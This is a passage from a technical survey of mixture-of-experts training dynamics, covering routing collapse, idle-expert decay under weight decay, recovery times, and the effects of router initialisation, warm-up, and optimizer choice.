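Such traps can last a long time even with exact gradients. In Mei and Osband's illustration, with the same three rewards but starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, ordinary policy gradient drifted towards an inferior action and took over 7,000 iterations to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a bad start from which training stayed near an inferior action for about 8 million iterations. For the same reason, a few poor experts in a mixture can keep a better expert from overtaking a mediocre leader.

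### No gradient below the cut

Under top-k routing, an expert's weights get no gradient from a token that the router sends only to other experts. The gradient on that expert's router logit depends on how the layer weights the selected experts. Some models use the softmax probabilities as they are, and others rescale the selected experts' probabilities to sum to one. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) found both rules among the five released models it tested.

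The video-editing model that Cao, Long and colleagues (2026) present in *VideoEditor-MoE* rescales:

weight of expert i = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over the selected experts)

Rescaling the selected experts' softmax probabilities to sum to one cancels the softmax denominator, so the weight of selected expert i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the selected experts. This is the same as selecting the experts first and applying the softmax only to their logits, so the other experts' logits get no gradient from the task.

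Without rescaling, an unselected expert's logit gets a gradient, but it usually pushes the logit further down. The gradient is −pⱼ Σ pᵢgᵢ, summed over the selected experts, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ. If the selected experts help, their gᵢ are negative, so the gradient on the unselected logit is positive and gradient descent lowers it. The logit would rise only if the selected experts were increasing the loss on balance. For example, with top-2 routing, probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and g = −1 for both selected experts, the gradients on the third and fourth logits are about +0.08 and +0.03, so both logits fall.

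An unselected expert's logit can still change for other reasons. Xu and colleagues split each change in a logit into a part due to the router's weights and a part due to the token vector, which keeps changing as the earlier layers train. An expert just below the cutoff may be selected again as a result, and an expert that still receives some tokens can also gain from what the router learns from them. But if an expert receives no tokens, neither part of the change depends on how useful the expert would be.

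*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes DenseMixer, a method that supplies the missing gradient. It selects experts as usual but treats the selection step as an identity map when it computes gradients, so every expert's logit gets a signal. The formula in *ProbMoE* (2026) shows that this requires every expert's output for the token, including the outputs of experts the router did not select. Training therefore loses most of the computational saving that justified sparse routing.

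*Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) raised this objection against earlier estimators of the same kind and proposed SparseMixer, which approximates the routing gradient from the experts that did run. The Switch Transformer did worse than a dense model in all three of the paper's pre-training settings, while mixture models trained with SparseMixer consistently did better than the dense model. These results are evidence that the neglected gradient matters for quality, but they don't show how many experts it would save from disuse. According to *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026), many newer methods still give unselected items no gradient signal.

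### Weight decay continues without the task

AdamW, the optimizer used to train many of these models, shrinks each weight at every step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This happens regardless of the gradient. The task gradient offsets the decay in a working expert, but an idle expert gets no task gradient, so after t steps its weight norm has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

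With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99997. Their norm halves about every 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps it is exp(−3), or about 5%, of its original value. If the learning rate falls during the run, the total shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A schedule that averages half the peak rate would leave 22% after 100,000 steps.

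The expert's output shrinks faster than its weights, because the token passes through several matrices in turn. In an expert with two matrices, a ReLU between them and no bias terms, shrinking the weights to 5% of their original size shrinks the output to 0.05², or 0.25%, of its original size. If the router selects this expert again, the expert adds almost nothing to the result. Its g is also close to zero, so the router learns little about whether to use it more.

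The best check of the formula comes from token embeddings, not experts. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training corpus is public. They found 251 input tokens with near-zero embedding vectors, none of which occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus. All but one of these vectors had norms between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², while the tokens that did occur had norms between 0.11 and 0.60. Given the model's learning-rate schedule and weight decay of 0.1, the formula predicts shrinkage by a factor of exp(−26) to exp(−27), and the measured factor was about exp(−26.3). An expert that stayed idle throughout such a run, under the same decay, would shrink by the same factor.

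In their survey of 291 model repositories, 101 models used one embedding table for both input and output, so the output softmax sent every row some gradient at every step. None of these models had vanished vectors for tokens that can occur in text, while 67 of the 190 models with separate tables did. It seems that under AdamW even a weak gradient can keep a weight from vanishing.

An older way of adding decay to Adam shrinks weights that have no task gradient much faster. It adds λW to the gradient of each weight W before Adam divides that gradient by a running estimate of its size. Without a task gradient, only λW is left, so Adam divides it by its own recent size and takes a step close to the full learning rate, whatever the value of λ. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.03 would lose most of its size within a few hundred steps.

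Cao and colleagues saw expert weights shrink this way when they expanded a pre-trained video model to 56 billion parameters. The expert weights fell to a median of 1.62% of their original scale, compared with 52.4% for the dense weights in the same run. The outputs of the feed-forward expert layers fell to 0.5% of those of neighbouring dense layers, compared with 97% under AdamW. Even experts that were still receiving tokens could shrink, because each expert gets a gradient only from its own tokens, scaled down by its routing weight, and the decay term outweighed that gradient.

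Whether weight decay shrinks an idle expert depends on the code. PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still apply weight decay to one whose gradient is zero. If the implementation stores all of a layer's experts in one tensor, the idle ones have zero gradients and shrink. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) specifies an AdamW update that leaves a parameter unchanged on any step where it has no gradient. Momentum also keeps moving weights after their gradient stops, as Ahrac and colleagues note, but at the usual settings this fades within a few dozen steps.

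Weight decay on the router makes an unselected expert easier to select, even as the expert becomes less useful. If the expert's row in the router gets no gradient, the row shrinks as well, and a logit of −3 for a given token vector rises to −0.15 over the same 100,000 steps.

### Which experts a router drops when they cannot change

Xu and colleagues work out where these softmax dynamics lead in a model simple enough to prove results about. Every expert runs, with no top-k selection. Each expert outputs a vector Eᵢ, and the loss is the squared distance between the mixture Σ pᵢEᵢ and a single target vector y.

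In the simplest version, the experts' outputs are fixed and only the router learns. Because the router's weights are positive and sum to one, the mixture always lies inside the convex hull of those outputs. The router can at best reach the point of the hull nearest to the target.

One of their examples has three experts whose outputs, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), form a triangle. A target of (0.30, 0.25) lies inside the triangle, so the best weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and every expert keeps a share. A target of (0.35, −0.20) lies below the triangle, and the nearest point is (0.35, 0) on the bottom edge. The best weights are then 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the third expert's probability goes to zero.

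In general, too, every expert loses its probability unless it lies on the smallest face of the hull that contains the nearest point. That face can be a corner, an edge, a side or the whole shape. If more experts lie on it than the mixture needs, the theorem doesn't determine which of them keep their probability.

The theorem holds only once the loss has fallen below a certain level. The router can also stop at a worse mixture where some expert has a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax gradient cannot raise a probability from zero. A probability computed from finite logits is never exactly zero, but the router can stay near such a point for a long time. In the example, the lowest loss at which the router could get stuck is 0.1625, and the optimum is 0.04. Starting from equal weights, the loss fell below 0.1625 after 5.4 time units. Xu and colleagues also tried 600 random starting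 points. By time 2,000, the router had settled on the right edge in 578 of these runs but not yet in the other 22.

The third expert declines slowly because the two softmax factors also slow a fall. Near the end, its probability x follows dx/dt ≈ −0.31x², so x ≈ 1/(0.31t). At time 2,000 this gives 0.0016, which matches the simulation. In this example, dropping the expert is right as long as the outputs stay fixed. It becomes a mistake only if the target moves or the expert could learn something better.

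### Why no probability reaches zero once the experts learn

When the experts train along with the router, each keeps a positive probability in the limit, because the error disappears before the router can drive any of their probabilities to zero.

Let r be the experts' learning rate divided by the router's, and n the number of experts. The experts can move the mixture towards the target by themselves, and the squared mixture weights always sum to at least 1/n, so the distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as exp(−rt/n). The logits change at a rate at most proportional to that distance, so their total change over all time is finite and no logit can go to minus infinity.

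The dropped expert keeps its probability because training stops pushing that probability down, not because the expert has become useful. For the triangle with the outside target and equal starting weights, Xu and colleagues' formula guarantees each expert a final probability of at least 0.0001 if the experts and router learn at the same rate. If the experts learn a tenth as fast, the guaranteed minimum is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The actual final probabilities may be much higher, but a bound this low cannot rule out that an expert is effectively never used.

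When experts learn slowly, the routing at first stays close to the path it would take if they were fixed. Over the first 40 time units of the triangle example, the difference was roughly proportional to r.

Xu and colleagues extend the result to other losses that are roughly quadratic near their minimum. The result doesn't extend to the logistic loss. With that loss, one item takes all the weight in Varre and colleagues' model.

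### How long recovery takes

Suppose now that conditions change and a suppressed expert deserves more weight. Let x be its probability, and let the w's be the other experts' shares of the remaining probability. Xu and colleagues show that

dx/dt = x(1 − x)² [Λ + x(1 + Σw²) Δ]

Here Δ is the suppressed expert's advantage over the weighted average of the others. Λ is a covariance computed among those others, positive if the most heavily used tend to be worse and negative if they tend to be better. When Λ is positive, training lowers the logits of the most used experts, and the probability they lose goes to the other experts, including a suppressed expert with no advantage. When Λ is negative, it works against recovery. In the reinforcement-learning example above, Λ is −0.034 and the other term is only +0.003, so the best action's probability falls.

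The time that an expert needs to climb from a small probability ε to a fixed threshold depends on how the bracket behaves on the way up:

- If Λ stays positive and dominates, x grows in proportion to itself, and the time grows as log(1/ε). Each tenfold reduction in ε adds the same amount.
- If Λ is zero and Δ stays positive, x grows in proportion to x², and the time grows as 1/ε. Each tenfold reduction multiplies the time by about ten.
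- More generally, if the bracket shrinks like x to the power α, with α above zero, the time grows as 1/ε to the power α.

These conditions must hold along the whole path, not only at its start. Xu and colleagues checked them by simulating forces they had constructed to fit each case, and the recovery times matched the formulas to within a few parts in ten million. This confirms the calculus but doesn't show which case applies to a real router.

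With two experts, Λ is zero because there is only one other expert, so recovery takes the slow form. Integrating the two-expert equation gives the time an expert takes to recover from ε to a threshold of 0.05 with a constant advantage of 1. The table compares this time with the times under two hypothetical rules that have the same advantage but fewer softmax factors.

| Starting probability | Two factors (gradient descent on logits) | One factor | No factor (probabilities move directly) |
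|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.7 | 1.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 494 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 4,996 | 6.27 | 0.10 |

An expert that starts at 0.01 takes 42 time units to reach 0.05. Nearly 26 of those are spent getting to 0.02, and the remaining three percentage points take about 16.

The column with one factor corresponds to the replicator equation, which some models of routing assume. If the router follows plain gradient descent, those models greatly overestimate recovery. With Adam, a real router may behave more like that column, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. This can cancel much of the first factor, at least until the gradients are as small as the constant epsilon in the divisor. The second factor comes from the softmax, so changing the optimizer doesn't remove it.

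If the advantage varies over time in the two-expert case, its running total has to reach the number in the table. An expert that is better on one day and worse on the next therefore makes no lasting progress. The equation also runs equally fast in both directions, so the longer a bad preference has lasted, the longer it takes to undo. For example, an expert that fell from 0.05 to 0.001 under a constant disadvantage of 1 took 494 units to get there, and it needs another 494 under the opposite advantage to return.

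### A paired test in a small Transformer

Xu and colleagues also tested part of this account in a trained network. Their Transformer has six layers, eight experts per layer, top-2 routing and 50 to 55 million parameters. They trained it with AdamW, without a balancing loss or router noise, to predict the next token in texts from the AG News dataset.

After 29,950 steps, they chose a target expert in each of the four middle layers, the one with the lowest mean probability that was still at least 0.05. They held it down for 1,024 steps, released it, and then shifted its router bias to set its mean probability to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. From each state, they trained two copies for another 1,024 steps on the same batches.

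The researchers trained one copy normally. In the other, they changed the router's gradient from one class of news, the class on which the target expert had its highest probability. They replaced that class's gradients for the target expert's row of the router and the most probable expert's row with the average of the two, so the direct gradient from that class no longer favoured either expert over the other.

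An expert counted as recovered once its mean probability was at least 0.05 at two evaluations in a row, 64 steps apart. The average counts cases that had not recovered by the end as 1,024 steps.

| | No tokens dropped (16 seeds) | Capacity factor 1.25 (8 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery time, normal training | 796.25 steps | 810.50 steps |
| Delay when the gradient difference is removed | 44.25 steps | 59.00 steps |
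| 95% confidence interval for the delay | 31.25 to 57.50 | 39.50 to 81.00 |
| Recovered within 1,024 steps, normal training | 44.5% | 40.6% |
| Recovered with the difference removed | 35.9% | 32.0% |

Both intervals exclude zero, and the delay also appeared when the researchers moved the threshold to 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08. But the delay is only 6% to 7% of the recovery time, so most of the recovery must have had other sources, such as the gradients from the other news classes or changes in the token vectors. Measurements on individual tokens also show a small effect. In the runs without dropped tokens, the log-odds of the target expert rose by 0.19 less over the 1,024 steps when the gradient difference was missing (95% interval 0.13 to 0.25), while a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 needs a rise of 1.65 to reach 0.05.

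As expected, experts with a higher starting probability were much more likely to recover. In normal training without dropped tokens, 86% of the experts that started at 0.04 recovered, compared with 58% from 0.02, 23% from 0.01 and 11% from 0.005. These results don't distinguish logarithmic from inverse growth in recovery time, because most of the experts that started low had not recovered when the experiment ended.

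The cause of the delay is still uncertain. No control run changed the gradient by the same amount in a different direction, so part of the delay might come from changing the gradient at all, whatever the direction. The researchers also used the same 512 sequences to select the experts, set their probabilities and measure recovery, and they chose mean recovery time as the outcome after seeing the trajectories. They list the control and independent test inputs as future work.

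Weight decay also has little effect in this experiment. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.01, it shrinks an idle expert's weights by only 0.2% over 1,024 steps. The target experts had trained for almost 30,000 steps before the suppression, so they were already useful when tokens reached them again. In separate runs, the researchers lifted the suppression without lowering the probability any further. Within 1,024 steps, the expert recovered in 24 of 32 cases without dropped tokens and in 29 of 32 with the capacity limit. An expert that never learned anything may well do worse.

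### How permanent the lock-in is

In the soft model with a square loss, a lasting advantage can bring a collapsed expert back, because every probability stays above zero. Papers often describe such experts as permanently dead, which is not strictly true in this model, but recovery can be slow enough to look permanent. For plain gradient descent, one time unit is 1/η steps, so 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 make 30 units. Recovery from a probability of 0.01 takes 42 units even with a constant advantage of 1, so the run would end first. These figures are not a forecast for a real model, because Adam usually takes much larger steps than plain gradient descent.

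Top-k routing makes the strict sense largely irrelevant. An expert with a limiting probability of 0.0001 still receives no tokens if it is never among the top k, and the gradient then has no advantage to act on. The theory also has only one target, whereas a real router handles many kinds of tokens. This could make recovery easier, since an expert needs only a few tokens to start learning again, or harder, since updates for one kind of token also move the logits for others. Nobody has yet estimated Λ and Δ in a network that collapsed on its own. Xu and colleagues list this as a next step.

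Experts that fall behind often recover, sometimes without intervention, and a balancing method can prevent long periods of disuse. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), whose models use a balancing bias, counts an expert as starved in a batch if it gets less than 5% of an even share. In its four largest models, the number of starved experts fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there.

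Without such help, an expert in a top-k layer also decays while the router doesn't select it. With a decay of 0.1, its weights shrink to about 1.5% of their original norm after 42 time units. If the router then selects it again, the expert has to learn almost from scratch while competing with experts that never stopped training.

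## Initialising the router and training it through the first steps

The easiest way to deal with idle experts is to prevent them early in training, because many routing choices settle within the first few thousand steps.

### How early routing settles

*OpenMoE* (2024) tracked which experts processed individual tokens, such as the word ending "ed", across checkpoints of a language model. Each token went to almost the same experts throughout, even after the share of code in the training data fell from 52% to 20% and the training objective changed. The router had probably learned its choices around the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak, according to the paper. The paper suggests that moving a token to an expert that has never processed it usually raises the loss, so training sends the token back.

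*OLMoE* (2024) measures how early routing settles using router saturation, the share of a token's selected experts at a given checkpoint that the final checkpoint also selects. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so two unrelated routers with even loads would agree on 12.5% of selections. In the most settled layers, saturation was about 60% after 5,000 steps, or 1% of pre-training, and about 80% after 40% of pre-training. Much of the routing therefore forms early, though even in these layers about 40% of the selections at step 5,000 differed from the final ones.

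Newer measurements also show that routing settles early. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found that saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps of an 11,029-step run and was above 70% in most layers by the midpoint. *Grouter* (2026) compared neighbouring checkpoints and found that assignments were volatile at first, then steady. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found early stabilisation in models of up to 8.5 billion parameters.

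The router settles while the experts are still changing. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) measured how quickly changes in each kind of weight died down over training, with higher scores meaning faster convergence. Router weights scored 0.151, attention weights 0.083 and expert weights 0.063. This is the unfavourable case in Xu and colleagues' theory, where a fast router can nearly exclude slow-learning experts.

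Routing settles last in the lowest layers. Layer 0 was the slowest to settle in both OLMoE and the 679-million-parameter model of *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025). According to *OLMoE*, this may be why the first layer is hard to balance, since an expert can suddenly receive many more tokens when assignments change.

High saturation doesn't mean the routing is good. A router that sent every token to the same eight experts from the first step to the last would have 100% saturation. Jha and colleagues argue that early settling may also do harm, because each expert then trains on a small, nearly fixed set of tokens and overfits when the data repeat. Their mixture models began to perform worse at four repetitions, compared with eight for dense models, and did worse than dense models at 32. Their evidence linking the overfitting to routing is correlational.

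### Uneven loads before the first update

A router can distribute tokens very unevenly before any training. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *Depth Scaling and Muon Enable Balanced Expert Usage in MoE Training*, trace the expert loads at random initialisation to the token vectors that enter the router. Top-k selection spreads the tokens over the experts when these vectors point in many directions, because a random router then gives them different logits. Nearly identical vectors get nearly identical logits, so most tokens go to the same few experts.

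We can estimate the size of this effect by writing each token vector as x = c + ξ, where c is the mean over the batch and ξ is what distinguishes the token. The logit of expert i is then wᵢ·c + wᵢ·ξ, where wᵢ is the expert's row in the router. The first term is the same for every token. If the vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of ρ, then c has length √ρ. For two experts with random rows, the typical difference between their logits due to c is proportional to √ρ, while the difference due to ξ varies between tokens by an amount proportional to √(1 − ρ). If the difference due to ξ is roughly normal and the difference due to c has its typical size, the expert favoured by c has the higher logit for a share Φ(√(ρ / (1 − ρ))) of tokens, where Φ is the normal distribution function.

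| Average similarity of the token vectors | Share that prefers the favoured expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% |

Token vectors often become more alike with depth. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that depth scaling counters this at initialisation. In a model with L blocks, it multiplies each block's output by 1/√L before adding it to the token vector. In an extreme case, every token starts with its own independent vector of length 1, and each of 24 blocks adds the same vector of length 1 to all tokens, in a new random direction for each block. The average similarity between tokens after the last block is 24/25, or 0.96. With depth scaling, the shared parts add up to a length of 1 instead of √24, and the similarity is 0.5. Real blocks also add content that differs between tokens, so the effect should be weaker.

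Training can later undo this diversity, or the router can learn to ignore the similarity between token vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found in their companion paper, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, that token vectors in gpt-oss-20b became more alike with depth, but the router's outputs did not become significantly more similar after layer 11. The router had learned to suppress the direction the vectors shared, which they attribute to its load-balancing loss. Depth scaling may therefore matter most in the early steps, before a balancing method has had time to work.

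Step 0 is therefore worth including in the load curves, because an imbalance at that point comes from the token vectors and the random weights, before any feedback between the router and the experts.

### Zero or small router weights

Shazeer and colleagues initialised the router's weights to zero, so every logit was zero and random noise alone decided which experts each token went to. This kept loads nearly even from the first step, before the balancing losses had any effect, because a very uneven start could exceed a device's memory.

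A router whose weights start at zero needs the noise. Without it, all the logits are tied, and code that breaks ties by index sends every token to the same k experts. The load curve shows this at once, because those experts each get N/k times the even share and the others get nothing. With noise, the loads in the first steps would be even whatever the experts were like, so they give no information about the router. Counting the loads again with the noise switched off helps, but that count is only meaningful once the weights have moved away from zero.

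Another option is to initialise the router with small random weights. This makes the probabilities more even, but without noise or a balancing bias it doesn't change the loads at step 0. Halving every router weight has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the softmax temperature, so the ranking of the experts stays the same. If the entries of the token vector have a mean square of 1 and the router weights have a standard deviation of σ, the logits have a standard deviation of σ√d, where d is the length of the vector. An expert whose logit is one standard deviation above another's has 2.7 times its probability when the logits' standard deviation is 1, and 1.4 times when it is 0.32.

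More even probabilities give the selected experts gradients of similar size and let the first updates easily overturn a random preference. Fedus and colleagues recommended reducing the scale of a Transformer's usual initialisation tenfold, which makes the standard deviation of the weights about 3.2 times smaller. After 3,500 steps, their 32-expert model had an average log-perplexity of 2.72 with the smaller scale and 3.60 with the usual one. Results also varied much more with the usual scale, with a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.68 rather than 0.01. But the researchers changed the initialisation of the whole network, so the result doesn't show how much the router's own weights contributed.

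Some models use the same standard deviation, σ, for the initial router weights at every width, which makes the initial logits larger in wider models. With σ = 0.02, the logits have a standard deviation of 0.45 at a width of 512 and 1.28 at a width of 4,096.

A good start over a few thousand steps may also be weak evidence of how the rest of the run will go. *OLMoE* compared a normal initialisation with one that cut off values beyond three standard deviations, again for the whole network. The two runs differed clearly only after about 450 billion tokens, or roughly 110,000 steps, when the run without the cut-off began to diverge.

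### What a large first step does to a wide router

Careful initial weights don't help much if the first update overwhelms them. Under the standard parameterisation, the initial weights shrink with the model's width but the learning rate doesn't. *Why Routers Freeze* (Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara, 2026) shows that under this parameterisation, as width goes to infinity with the number of experts fixed, the router's logits diverge after one step of feature learning. The softmax or sigmoid then saturates, and the router's gradients vanish.

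For a single token with vector x, the gradient on an expert's row is a multiple of x. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate η, against the sign of its gradient. The expert's logit for the same token therefore changes by about η times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. If those entries are roughly normal with a variance of 1, the change is about 0.8ηd, where d is the width, so it grows in proportion to the width.

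If two experts start with equal logits and receive updates in opposite directions with η = 0.001, their logits are then 0.8 apart at a width of 512, and the favoured expert has a probability of 69%. At a width of 4,096, the logits are 6.5 apart and the probability is 99.9%. The softmax factor p(1 − p) is then about 170 times smaller than at an even split, so the router is slow to correct the choice, even if it was arbitrary. In a batch of varied tokens, the gradients partly cancel and the gap between the logits is smaller.

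If a router freezes, its load curve should jump within the first few steps and then go flat. The curve can also be flat because the router has settled properly, so it helps to log the size of the logits and the router's gradient as well. Logits that grow rapidly while the gradient drops to nearly zero suggest freezing.

Dhir and colleagues' remedy is a version of μP, the maximal update parameterisation, for mixture-of-experts models. μP sets the initial scale and learning rate of each weight matrix according to its dimensions, so that updates have a similar effect at every width. For a matrix that turns a wide vector into a fixed number of outputs, as a router does, μP normally makes Adam's learning rate proportional to 1/d, which would cancel the factor d above. They show that their scaling restores stability and lets a learning rate found on a narrow model work on a wider one.

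Under this scaling, soft routing still leaves all experts statistically identical in the limit, so they never specialise. With a softmax, the router also receives no gradient, because no expert is more useful than the average. Top-k selection breaks the symmetry in a model of finite width, because small random differences still decide which experts the router selects. Those experts then train on different tokens and diverge. The sensitivity to small leads that can cause a lock-in therefore also starts specialisation.

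*How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found both problems in image classifiers with soft softmax routing. Under the standard parameterisation, the highest stable learning rate fell as the models got wider, and validation performance got worse. Under μP, the learning rate carried over between widths, but the router's logits went to zero and performance did not keep improving with width. The paper also calls this collapse, although the routing becomes uniform, which is the opposite of routing collapse as described so far.

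*Hyperparameter transfer for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that even with the right scaling with width, mixture models need well-chosen constant multipliers to train stably, while in dense models tuning these multipliers can improve performance but doesn't seem necessary for stability.

### Warm-up

Warm-up makes the early jumps smaller. If the learning rate rises linearly over 500 steps, the first step uses 1/500 of the peak rate. If every update pushed in the same direction, the changes would take about 31 steps to add up to one full-sized step. During those steps the experts process more data, and an arbitrary first preference can reverse. But warm-up doesn't remove the dependence on width, so a router that would freeze after one full step can still freeze later.

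Learning-rate warm-up can also delay trouble until the learning rate is high. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained models with 55 and 108 million active parameters, whose routers select 4 of 32 experts. Each expert had a balancing bias, a number added to its score for selection only, which moved up or down by 0.001 per step to even out the loads. The learning rate warmed up over 500 steps.

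In the smaller model, the trouble came from the token vectors entering the first mixture layer. When most of the network was trained with Muon, an optimizer that has replaced AdamW in many recent models, these vectors shared a direction that gave the same experts an advantage on every token. The vectors' average cosine similarity was at most 0.2 at step 100. It passed 0.2 again at steps 310 to 340, towards the end of the warm-up, and averaged 0.43 to 0.48 over steps 501 to 1,262. The gap between the experts' highest and lowest average scores peaked at 0.64 to 0.99, at steps 490 to 720.

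The balancing bias changed too slowly to prevent the overload. The difference between two experts' biases can change by at most 0.002 per step, so closing a gap of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps. Monitoring only the first 100 steps would have missed the whole episode. Hernanz used only one warm-up length, so we don't know whether a longer one would have prevented the overload or only delayed it.

To test the explanation, Hernanz repeated the first 3,000 steps but subtracted the batch mean from the first router's input, leaving the experts' inputs unchanged. Over steps 501 to 1,262, the busiest expert's load fell from 3.3–4.7 times the even share to 1.11–1.16 times. The loss at step 3,000 changed by no more than 0.0012. This is strong evidence that the shared direction caused the overload. For practical use, Hernanz suggests subtracting a running mean, because a batch mean makes a token's routing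 depend on the other tokens in its batch.

### The optimizer and the router's learning rate

Muon's effect on expert loads depends on the layer. Muon replaces the update of each weight matrix with one whose singular values are all about equal. If a router has fewer experts than input dimensions and its update has full rank, every expert's row moves about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. This should weaken the feedback in which a busy expert gets larger updates.

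Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick find that Muon preserves balance better than AdamW during training. As Hernanz describes the experiment, they trained a 500-million-parameter model on mathematical text without any balancing method. Over the first 1,000 steps, expert use became unbalanced under AdamW and stayed more even under Muon, except in the first layer of the models without depth scaling, where it was about equally uneven under both. The experiment used one seed and the same learning rate for both optimizers.

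In Hernanz's runs without the balancing bias, the loads averaged over the layers were again more even under Muon. But in the first mixture layer they were less even, and the busiest expert took 7.7 to 7.9 times its even share, where the maximum is 8. The table gives that layer's figures with the bias, averaged over three seeds of the smaller model.

| Optimizer | Busiest expert's load, steps 501 to 1,262 (even share = 1) | Final validation loss |
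|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.14 | 3.253 |
| Muon | 4.06 | 3.175 |
| Muon, with AdamW for the routers | 6.63 | 3.177 |
| Muon at half the learning rate | 1.73 | 3.166 |

The most balanced run had the highest loss, so a smooth load curve alone is not enough reason to choose AdamW. Halving Muon's learning rate removed most of the overload and lowered the loss slightly. Hernanz had tuned the original rate on runs half as long, and the best rate tends to fall as runs get longer. In the larger model, the busiest expert still had 2.2 to 2.8 times its even share under Muon over the last 10,000 of about 46,000 steps, compared with 1.07 times under AdamW.

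Much of this doesn't show in averages over the layers, because the busiest expert in each of the smaller model's other mixture layers averaged less than 1.32 times its share after the warm-up.

Published recipes use different optimisers for the router. From the technical reports, Hernanz concludes that DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use Muon, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses AdamW because Muon made its router unstable early in training. Hernanz's results favour Muon for the router if Muon also trains the rest of the network. With AdamW, about half of the first router's update lay along the direction that all tokens share, compared with 16% under Muon. A step in that direction moves an expert's logit by about the same amount for every token, so whole batches shift between experts. These results may not apply to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses a different balancing method and has 6 billion active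 parameters, over 50 times as many as Hernanz's larger model.

No comparison in this report changed only the router's learning rate during pre-training. A low rate is meant to give the experts time to improve before the router drops any of them. If the rate is too low, however, the router stays close to its random starting point and the experts train on an arbitrary division of the tokens. The load on each expert would then barely change, whether or not the division was even. With a high rate, the load should jump from expert to expert.

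*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) tested a rate of zero at the start of reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model. In the layer it tracked, a trainable router raised the busiest expert's load from 6 to 16 times the mean within 20 steps. The share of experts with less than a tenth of the mean load rose from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring only the router's original weights at step 20 brought back nearly the initial balance without affecting benchmark scores. A frozen router kept the loads flat. These results show that changes in the router caused the imbalance. They do not justify freezing a new router, because this one had already learned its task when the researchers froze it.

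*OpenMoE* suggests removing the trainable router after the warm-up, because the router's choices depended almost entirely on the token's identity and hardly on context. But in gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the same word activated different experts in different contexts, especially in later layers. They think OpenMoE was undertrained. OLMoE's selections also kept changing well after the first 5,000 steps, so removing the router early would probably prevent useful learning.

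### Starting with dense, random or fixed routing

Another option is to train the experts before the router's choices have much effect. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its model, the router's weights start at zero, and an exploration stage comes before the router learns. The paper proves that the router then learns, with high probability, to send each cluster of data to experts suited to it. However, the proof covers a router trained in a single step, which is far from how a language model learns.

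In a dense phase, every expert processes every token, so every expert receives a gradient. During training, *VER* (2025), a vision model for robots, explores combinations of experts before it enforces sparse selection. A short dense phase can add little computation. For a layer that normally selects 8 of 64 experts, dense routing takes eight times the expert computation, but using it for 1% of the steps adds only 7% to the total expert computation.

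Switching from dense to sparse routing can suddenly shrink the layer's output. If eight experts have equal probabilities and the router begins to select two, their weights add up to 0.25 instead of 1 unless the layer rescales them. A dense phase can also leave the experts too similar, as the symmetry result of Dhir and colleagues suggests, so that small differences decide the routing after the switch. Load counts are useless during the dense phase because every expert receives every token, so the steps to watch are the first thousand after the switch.

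Random routing adds no computation and gives every expert about the same number of tokens. But all experts then see the same mix of data, so they are unlikely to specialise. The load is even by design until the learned router takes over, and Tao and colleagues warn that this makes throughput figures under random assignment optimistic.

Some models avoid learned routing in the layers where it is hardest to balance. According to Hernanz, DeepSeekMoE and IQuest-Q1 use an ordinary dense network in the first layer because routing there is hard to balance, and DeepSeek-V4 assigns tokens in its first three mixture layers by a fixed rule based on token identity. Another team kept the experts of the first mixture layer in use by adding a temporary language-modelling loss to that layer's output. A dense first layer doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Hernanz's models have one and overload still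 appeared in the next layer.

### Experts copied from a dense model

Upcycling starts from a trained dense model. It copies each feed-forward network into several identical experts, puts a new router in front of them, and continues training. Every expert starts with the same trained weights, so the router cannot come to favour one merely because its random initial weights were better.

When the experts start as identical copies of a dense model's layer, the router cannot learn which expert is better for which tokens until the copies have become different by training on different tokens. If the layer rescales the selected weights to sum to one, its output is at first the same whichever experts the router selects, so the task gradient on the router is exactly zero. The initial loads therefore depend only on the router's random weights and the token vectors. Without rescaling, the router can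 at first learn only to raise or lower the total weight of the selected experts. The layer's output also starts too small, at about a quarter of the dense model's if the router selects two of eight experts with equal probabilities.

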